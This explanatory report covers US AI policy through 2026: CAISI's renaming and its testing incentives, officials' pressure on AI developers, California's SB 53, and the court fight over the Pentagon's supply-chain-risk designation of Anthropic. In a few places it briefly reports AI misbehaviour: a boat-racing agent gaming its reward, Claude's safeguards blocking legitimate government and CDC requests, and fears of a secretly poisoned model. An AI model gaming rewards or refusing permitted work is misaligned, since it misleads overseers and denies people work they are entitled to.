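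*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". According to the accord's text, laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's old topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now uses the new term and was last modified the day after the order. Other agencies have been slower. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some still wrote "AI". The new term is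 confusing partly because AI developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds. CAISSI tests ordinary commercial models, which don't have to meet that description.

This second name change seems to have had no effect on what the office tests, whereas the 2025 change came with a new list of tasks.

### Reasons to submit a model and to act on the results

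A developer decides whether to submit a model for federal testing and, later, what to do about any problems the testers find. The changes since 2025 have often affected these two decisions in different ways.

| Change | Effect on submitting a model | Effect on acting on the results |
|---|---|---|
| New name and purpose in 2025 | Stronger incentive, because cooperating with CAISI no longer means endorsing a "safety" body that officials distrust | Little change |
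| May 2026 agreements | Stronger, because more rivals take part | Unclear, because the terms are no longer on Commerce's website |
| End of most public reports | Stronger, because a bad result is less likely to embarrass the developer | Weaker, because fewer people can notice inaction |
| Up to 30 days' early access | Weaker for a developer in a close race | Somewhat stronger, because there is time for repairs before release |
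| Changes of director and a small budget | Weaker, because the feedback is worth less | Weaker, because testers have less time to follow up |
| September accord | Slightly stronger, if CAISSI can serve as the outside evaluator | Slightly stronger, because a board committee should hear about problems |

The end of public reports matters most for the second decision. Suppose a test shows that users can easily get around a model's safeguards against hacking requests, and suppose fixing this would cost the developer $5 million. Without the repair, there is a 2% chance of an incident that costs the developer $100 million. The expected loss is $2 million, which isn't enough to justify the repair.

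If CAISI publishes the finding and the developer ignores it, there might be a 50% chance that customers notice and the developer loses $10 million. That adds $5 million to its expected loss, bringing the total to $7 million, so the repair is worthwhile. If the finding stays secret, the chance that customers notice might fall to 5%, and the total to $2.5 million. A purely self-interested developer would then leave the weakness in place. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever a repair costs more than the developer's expected loss from an incident but less than that loss plus the expected damage to its reputation.

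Developers still have some reason to act on findings that are kept secret. They may care about the harm, and they learn something useful from a private report. They can also publish the findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the British institute's results. But a company that chooses what to disclose will be tempted to describe the problems it has fixed and leave out the rest.

The government still sees the results, and it can hurt a developer more than most customers can. After the export controls on Mythos and Fable, no developer could assume that voluntary testing was the only obstacle to selling its model. Developers therefore have a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, and handing over a model early is one way to do so.

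It is a weaker reason to fix what the testers find. Developers would have had a strong reason to fix those problems if officials had blocked models for poor results and released them once the problems were fixed. Transformer's account suggests that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on what happened to Mythos. A developer that believes this may see more benefit in meeting with the treasury secretary than in improving its safeguards.

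A developer that shares its model for the 30 days of early access may lose a month to a rival that doesn't, so each has some reason not to share, even if all of them would accept the same delay. A legal requirement would solve this, but the order rules one out. The meetings and agreements could help if each developer trusts the others to take part, but that trust is harder to build when nobody outside can check who has submitted which model, and when.

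### How independent the office is now

AISI was part of the Commerce Department and the administration could replace its leaders, so it was never legally independent. But it had some distance from the president's advisers, and it published results that outsiders could compare with companies' claims about themselves.

CAISI has since lost much of that distance from the White House. In April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help run CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to both men. By November, ABC News was reporting that CAISI staff answered to the White House. The arrangement seems to be informal, based on Lutnick's invitation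 and not on any law.

The argument for the change is that CAISI's main weakness was a lack of influence. Its evaluators could do excellent work that nobody used when Mythos came up for a decision. Kratsios and Cairncross can take a finding directly to the president. A White House official also told The Information that there had been coordination problems. On this view, the substance of the work survived both name changes and is now closer to decision-makers.

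The case against it is that the same people can now influence the tests, decide who sees the results and decide how to respond. Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. Burns's removal also gave staff reason to think they could lose their jobs over a connection with an unpopular company, which might make them more careful about results that favor that company or embarrass a better-connected one.

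There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but with most reports unpublished, outsiders would have little chance of detecting it. Officials have openly removed a director after four days and ended most publication, which is stronger evidence of lost independence. Neither step followed directly from the 2025 renaming. CAISI continued to publish critical evaluations for almost a year under its new name, and most publication ended only after the White House had come to see the tests as important because of Mythos.

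Congress could restore some protection by writing the office's duties into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would do so and raise the office's funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that the office could then do much the same work as it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million, move the office out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

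## Officials' accusations against AI developers in 2025

In 2025 officials put pressure on AI developers through accusations as well as through orders, contract clauses and testing agreements, which have a text that developers can read. A House committee chairman asked 16 companies about censorship, and Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations for chatbots' answers about Trump. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. These accusations could influence what companies did even though they changed no rules.

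### How jawboning works

In jawboning, an official informally pressures a private company to do something that the official cannot, or would rather not, order it to do. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, gives an example from the early 1960s, when President John F. Kennedy wanted steel companies to hold their prices down and critics accused him of using the threat of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts to make them do so.

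Jawboning works because giving in is often cheap. In a hypothetical case, an attorney general dislikes a chatbot's answer, which the developer could change with $1,000 of staff time. An investigation would cost the developer $5 million in legal fees and lost sales. With only a 1% chance of an investigation, the expected loss is $50,000, so a purely self-interested developer changes the answer even if it would probably win in court. A real company can make the same calculation after one phone call, and the public may never hear about it.

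Officials can also give a developer more reason to drop a safety measure. A developer that expects public attacks for supporting a safety law or publishing a warning has to weigh those attacks along with the measure's other drawbacks.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

American officials may criticize companies as harshly as they like, but the First Amendment forbids them to use state power to make a company suppress speech that the officials could not lawfully suppress themselves. The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024.

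After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, sent them letters about the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA, a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also told one insurer privately that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. An appeals court found nothing coercive in this, but the Supreme Court let the NRA's lawsuit proceed. The Court asked whether her conduct, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, and Lakier notes that an official can break the rule against coercion even if the company doesn't give in.

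The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists four factors that courts consider: the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The Supreme Court called these factors helpful but declined to make them a rigid test.

Lakier argues that after *Vullo*, even members of Congress can unconstitutionally coerce people, especially committee chairs, who can threaten a hearing or a bill. She finds it harder to say when public shaming becomes coercion. The rule has some force against federal officials. AEI's *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?* describes an April 2026 ruling that two former senior Trump officials had likely violated a woman's rights by coercing Facebook to remove her group about sightings of immigration agents.

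### The House letters

On March 13, 2025, Representative Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 companies for information. The committee's *Letters*, an index of its correspondence, gives the subject as "Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies". The committee lists the requests as letters, which have no legal force of their own, although Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* called them subpoenas.

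The recipients were the same 16 companies that had signed the Biden White House's voluntary safety commitments. Jordan may have chosen them only because they had dealt with that White House, and his subject line presented them as possible victims of pressure, not as culprits. Still, every company that had signed the commitments now faced a censorship inquiry, while xAI, which had not signed, received no letter.

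The immediate burden was finding documents and paying lawyers, but the companies also had to consider what Jordan might do next. Two weeks earlier he had subpoenaed five of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) over foreign censorship, so they knew he was willing to use subpoenas. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that demands for documents can turn up embarrassing emails, which politicians then use to shame a company into changing its policies. Jordan had used this method for years, according to Platformer. Any replies to the March letters would have gone to the committee, not the public.

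### Missouri's questions about Trump

Jordan was asking whether officials had pressed companies to censor AI. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, pressed companies himself in letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He objected to the answers a nonprofit group got when it asked six chatbots to rank presidents on antisemitism. In his July 9 letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three of the six, including Microsoft's Copilot, had put Trump last.

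Bailey's office gave inconsistent accounts of the evidence. The Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as the chatbots that ranked Trump last, but omits Microsoft's Copilot. If the press release is right, Bailey was asking Microsoft to explain a ranking that Copilot did not give.

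Bailey asked whether Microsoft had ever designed its algorithms to disfavor people for their politics. He also wanted all documents about the training data and design choices behind the ranking. He called this "voluntary compliance" but mentioned two possible consequences:

- **Consumer-protection law.** Bailey can enforce a Missouri statute against false advertising and deception. He suggested that Microsoft had misled customers about its chatbot's accuracy, but the letter does not quote any advertisement.
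- **Loss of immunity.** Bailey warned that biased answers might cost Microsoft the federal "safe harbor" for neutral publishers. He presumably meant Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It has no requirement of political neutrality, and it may not cover text written by a company's own chatbot anyway.

A state can investigate a company that advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly slants it, but the Supreme Court held in *Vullo* that officials may not enforce even a valid law in order to suppress speech. Lakier told Platformer that Bailey could not use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how companies' products "speak about or rank President Trump". Under the four factors, Bailey's threat is a much clearer case of coercion than Jordan's letters, because Bailey had direct power over the companies and named the laws he might use.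 His office had helped bring the lawsuit that accused the Biden administration of pressuring social media companies, and he cited that case in the letter.

The companies did not publicly defend their right to offer chatbots that ranked Trump last. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment or did not respond when Platformer asked. Their silence doesn't show that they changed any answers. Douek thought the companies would win in court but said the formal rule "doesn't matter if the political incentives are to try to appease".

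### The exchange between Sacks and Anthropic

The most public dispute began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. He published it on October 13, 2025, after giving it as a talk at a conference in Berkeley. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only furniture and clothes, but Clark thought AI would turn out to be "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

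Clark described himself as optimistic about the technology and also "deeply afraid". He cited a 2016 OpenAI system trained on a boat-racing game, which had learned to drive in circles, collecting points and setting its boat on fire, instead of finishing the race. He also said that Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of awareness of its own situation than earlier ones, and that AI tools were beginning to write some of the code for their successors. He proposed that the public force companies to publish data about whatever worried people, such as job losses, children's safety or AI systems that don't do what their developers intend.

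Sacks replied on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

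Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, soon joined in, complaining of an "AI safety industrial complex" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). On October 20 Reid Hoffman, a Democratic donor whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". In a post quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Sacks replied that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda "to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California".

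Anthropic's chief executive responded on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which did not mention Sacks by name. He stressed Anthropic's work for the government, including a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and praised Vance's recent remarks on AI. But he defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's new AI safety law, and its opposition to a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1.

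Sacks had not threatened a penalty. Nolan reported that he denied targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. In his view, the company had deliberately presented itself as an enemy of the administration. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

Sacks had reportedly designed the order against "woke AI" three months before he called Anthropic woke, so a company with federal contracts had reason to worry about them. In December, Amodei went to Washington to meet administration officials and senators. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described the trip as an attempt to repair strained relations.

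The posts were probably lawful criticism under *Vullo*, since Sacks mentioned no consequences and could not fine or prosecute anyone. Such statements can become evidence in court if the government later punishes the company. After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026, a judge cited posts by Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as evidence of retaliation, according to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*.

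### Three different charges

Sacks accused Anthropic of being politically biased, promoting regulation out of self-interest, and exaggerating the dangers of AI. Each accusation could be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

Amodei denied that Claude was unusually biased. He cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, in which Claude was less biased than most major competitors, and the Stanford study, in which OpenAI's models did worse. These studies are good evidence against the claim that Anthropic was especially woke, but not against the broader complaint that most chatbots lean left. SB 53 would also be a poor way to "backdoor" woke AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes duties to adopt written safety frameworks and report safety incidents, which don't concern the political slant of what a chatbot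 tells its users.

Sacks's accusation of exaggeration had some basis. Clark wrote that he was "sure" AI "is coming to life", although he added that his argument did not depend on whether AI systems are really self-aware. Such warnings can make a company's product sound more powerful, and 404 Media noted that many of the industry's strongest critics would agree with Sacks that the warnings are self-serving.

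A self-serving warning can still be true, however. In June 2026 Sacks, who had left his White House post, defended restrictions on foreigners' use of Anthropic's new model. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that he said the aim was to keep people from getting a "cyber weapon". That description is hard to reconcile with dismissing Anthropic's warnings as fear-mongering, though it doesn't vindicate the whole of Clark's essay, which stressed dangers other than hacking.

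### The case for regulatory capture

The accusation of regulatory capture is about who benefits from the laws Anthropic supports. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly. OpenAI said only after the law had passed that it could "live with it".

Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, so a law requiring one would cost it little. A competitor without one would have to hire staff and change how it works. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a company backs a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself. Such rules hurt small firms most, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. A $2 million compliance program would take 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million a year, but only about 0.03% of Anthropic's, which was then running at about $7 billion a year.

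Supporters of the charge can add that other states might follow California. If many states pass their own versions of its law, a startup will need lawyers who understand all of them. Krishnan accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Exemptions for small companies may not last, because a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which companies California's law covers (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

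### What SB 53 asks of smaller firms

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It uses two thresholds, one for the computing power used to train a model and one for the developer's annual revenue:

| Company | Main publication duties |
|---|---|
| Startup that builds an app on another company's model | None |
| Developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with revenue of $500 million or less | A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model |
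| Developer of such a model, with revenue above $500 million | A transparency report that includes assessments of catastrophic risk, plus a safety framework that the developer must publish and follow |

Amodei's claim that the law exempted every company with revenue below $500 million was not quite accurate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that every developer above the computing threshold must publish transparency reports. For a smaller developer, these cover basic facts such as a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, most of which it would probably publish anyway.

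Few startups would reach the computing threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A company that can afford this may have little revenue, but it has very rich investors. The threshold will protect fewer startups as computing gets cheaper, unless California raises it.

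These thresholds make it hard to believe that Anthropic supported SB 53 to crush startups. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption, and that startups were among its most important customers. SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties on the biggest companies, including Anthropic, and none of the other big companies publicly asked for the law.

A more careful version of the charge is that the exemption protects a startup only until it becomes a serious competitor. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, so a successful rival could quickly pass $500 million in revenue. But at that size, a $2 million program would take only 0.4% of revenue.

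Clark said he backed a state law because Congress had not acted. He preferred a single federal standard, and compared disclosure by AI developers to food labels. Anthropic's support for disclosure predated Sacks's attack on the company. In July 2025, its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised much of the Plan and called for transparency standards for AI development. Anthropic may have been acting partly out of self-interest, since a federal standard would also impose costs on its rivals, but such a standard would avoid the patchwork of state laws that Sacks objected to.

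Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's influence. Ninety-nine senators had voted to let states keep regulating AI, and the Colorado law that Trump attacked in December 2025 dealt with algorithmic discrimination, not the severe risks Anthropic emphasizes. Sacks was a venture capitalist with interests of his own, and 404 Media argued that working for the president was a better way to shape regulation to benefit one's investments than publishing essays.

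Anthropic probably did gain something from SB 53, because the law required its competitors to follow a practice it had already adopted. But Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had also published safety frameworks by the time it passed. For them, the main new burden was that they could no longer abandon those frameworks whenever they liked.

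## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the court rulings

David Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025 but did not threaten a penalty. Four months later, the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. In response, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. The dispute is the most severe test so far of how much a usage restriction can harm the developer that imposes it. Two courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

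### Two limits in a military contract

Until 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards of the same size that summer.

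Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. For example, it permitted offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully buy records of where millions of people have been, and AI could turn those records into a profile of each person. He objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models might therefore remove that objection, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

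Both limits existed only as written policy. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing them.

### The deadline and the ban

In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term allowing the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

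The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore less about any planned operation than about who would decide which uses to allow. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but Michael saw it as a demand for a role in approving military operations.

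Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

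Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted his order to all federal agencies. He allowed up to six months for a phase-out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

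Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic learned of it on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

### What rival developers accepted

Anthropic's main American rivals accepted versions of the term it refused. In February, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced an agreement on February 27, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Google reportedly followed in April with a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose.

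OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract restricted the weapons use only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, OpenAI's limit could weaken too, while Anthropic's would have stayed the same. After criticism, OpenAI added firmer wording on surveillance in early March. It also kept control of its technical safeguards, which can block a request even if the contract allows it.

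In a message to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken his company's place, which is a reason to discount his judgment somewhat. Still, the agreements show that a developer could keep some limits if it wrote them as descriptions of existing law and gave up any claim to decide for itself.

### Why two courts heard the case

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert those systems. Congress passed the law in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers would plant flaws in military computer systems.

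The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The heads of other agencies can also use its exclusion power, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Its definition of risk is broader, covering "any person", rather than only an adversary, who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) how this split the litigation. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 law. The 2010 law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged the designation under that law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, in a federal trial court in San Francisco. It filed both cases on March 9.

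### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked all three actions on March 26. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential adversary for disagreeing with it. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial, because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts.

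Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same actions anyway.

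Most of Lin's evidence of motive came from the government's statements. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael wrote that the risk had begun as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and had become unacceptable partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had complained in his post of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

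The government's behavior also made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Michael kept negotiating after calling Anthropic a hostile party. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited by Lin.

The technical case for the designation largely failed, leaving the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a battle. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the military had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model first. The government offered no rebuttal. Its lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

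Lin also found that the government had violated due process. Before a security-risk label on a domestic company takes effect, the government generally has to tell the company its reasons and let it respond. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms but learned the basis for the designation only after it sued. Earlier notice might have mattered, since Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to switch Claude off.

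Her statutory findings were narrower. She held that the 2010 law covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company that openly insists on a contract term is not a saboteur. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but nothing in the record showed that he had. The Pentagon's own rules also required its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorized the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

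Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that some agencies had taken only interim steps. She also stressed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude at any time.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict.

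The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs filed in the case by 149 former judges, retired military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Alan Rozenshtein, who had thought the order against "woke AI" was probably constitutional, supported Anthropic in this case.

On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law.

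The ruling depended on how to read that law's definition. Anthropic argued that the definition covers people with hostile intentions, because its list of dangers begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. The majority gave the later words their ordinary dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skillfully, and to "deny" its use can mean to decline to allow it. On this reading, according to the opinion as quoted by CCIA, the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

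The majority also relied on Claude's record. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges cited built-in restrictions that had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026), Katsas warned of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

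Parts of this record look weaker in Lin's account. One refusal affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude. Claude's misuse safeguards blocked some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the overseas operation but did nothing to stop it, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Still, both incidents happened, and a military planner could reasonably worry about another.

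On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of the 2018 law. She used the same rules of interpretation and the law's history in Congress, and concluded that it was about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She added that under the majority's definition, a contractor that can enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

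The text partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item on the list, which suggests that the others need no malice. But readers usually expect the items that follow "sabotage" in a list to be similar to it. Henderson's point about consequences seems more persuasive, because ordinary software licenses contain many restrictions that the seller can enforce. The majority would presumably answer that an official must also find an exclusion necessary for national security, but that requirement offers little protection if courts defer to the official's finding.

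### The disagreement about motive

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, which use different words. They are much harder to reconcile on retaliation, because the same officials made both designations on the same day for mostly the same reasons.

The timing fits both accounts. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and said Anthropic could avoid it by accepting the term. This supports the D.C. Circuit's view that the contract was the cause. But Amodei had already discussed the subject publicly in a January essay and a February 12 interview with *The New York Times*. Lin found no mention of supply-chain risk in the record until after the disagreement had become public, although Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years.

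Lin also had a broader case than the D.C. Circuit, covering Trump's order and the ban on contractors as well as a designation. A dispute over one military contract cannot easily explain a ban at the housing finance agency. It is a more plausible reason for the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which was all the D.C. Circuit was reviewing. Officials were probably motivated both by the contract dispute and by a wish to punish Anthropic's speech, and the evidence for the second motive is strongest for the broadest measures.

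### The government's best case

A buyer does not have to depend on a supplier that can refuse some uses of its product. Suppose the Air Force builds Claude into its mission-planning software, and during a war commanders want to use it in a way they consider lawful but Anthropic considers forbidden by the contract. They could use it anyway and face a lawsuit, call the company and wait, or do without the software. An elected government should not have to make that choice because of a company's opinion about the limits of surveillance or weapons. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

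Anthropic accepted much of this. It agreed that the military makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The right to choose a supplier justifies ending the contract, but justifying a designation requires a further argument.

The best such argument is that even if the Pentagon stops buying Claude directly, it may still get Claude inside a product that another company sells it. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with subcontractors, and cited one that limits subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But that rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might well include Claude. The Pentagon could also ban Claude contract by contract, though this would be slower and easier to get wrong.

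This argument supports a narrow exclusion from military systems, which is roughly what the D.C. Circuit upheld, but not Trump's order to civilian agencies or the attempt to stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

### How far this was about censorship

Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of putting "Silicon Valley ideology" above American lives. Officials had used this language about biased chatbots since 2025. In his January memo, Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms and, in the same subsection, told the Pentagon to avoid models with ideological "tuning".

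Neither of Anthropic's limits concerned what a chatbot tells its users about politics. Claude could have satisfied both Unbiased AI Principles while Anthropic still barred its use in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's formal case did not rest on political slant either. Michael's memo was about control, trust and Anthropic's dealings with the press.

The censorship argument therefore explains little about why the dispute began, though it probably helps explain why it escalated. Officials who already regarded Anthropic as a political opponent had reason to read its refusal as defiance, and calling the company "woke" turned a disagreement over contract terms into a political fight familiar to Trump's supporters.

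The only finding of suppressed speech in this dispute was against the government. Lin wrote that officials had tried to make "a public example" of a company for criticizing them, which is much closer to censorship in the strict sense than a clause about drones.

### The position in December 2026

Each court's ruling covers different government actions, so Anthropic remains shut out of the Pentagon but not of the rest of the government.

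| Government action | Legal basis | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude | None cited | Blocked by the California court |
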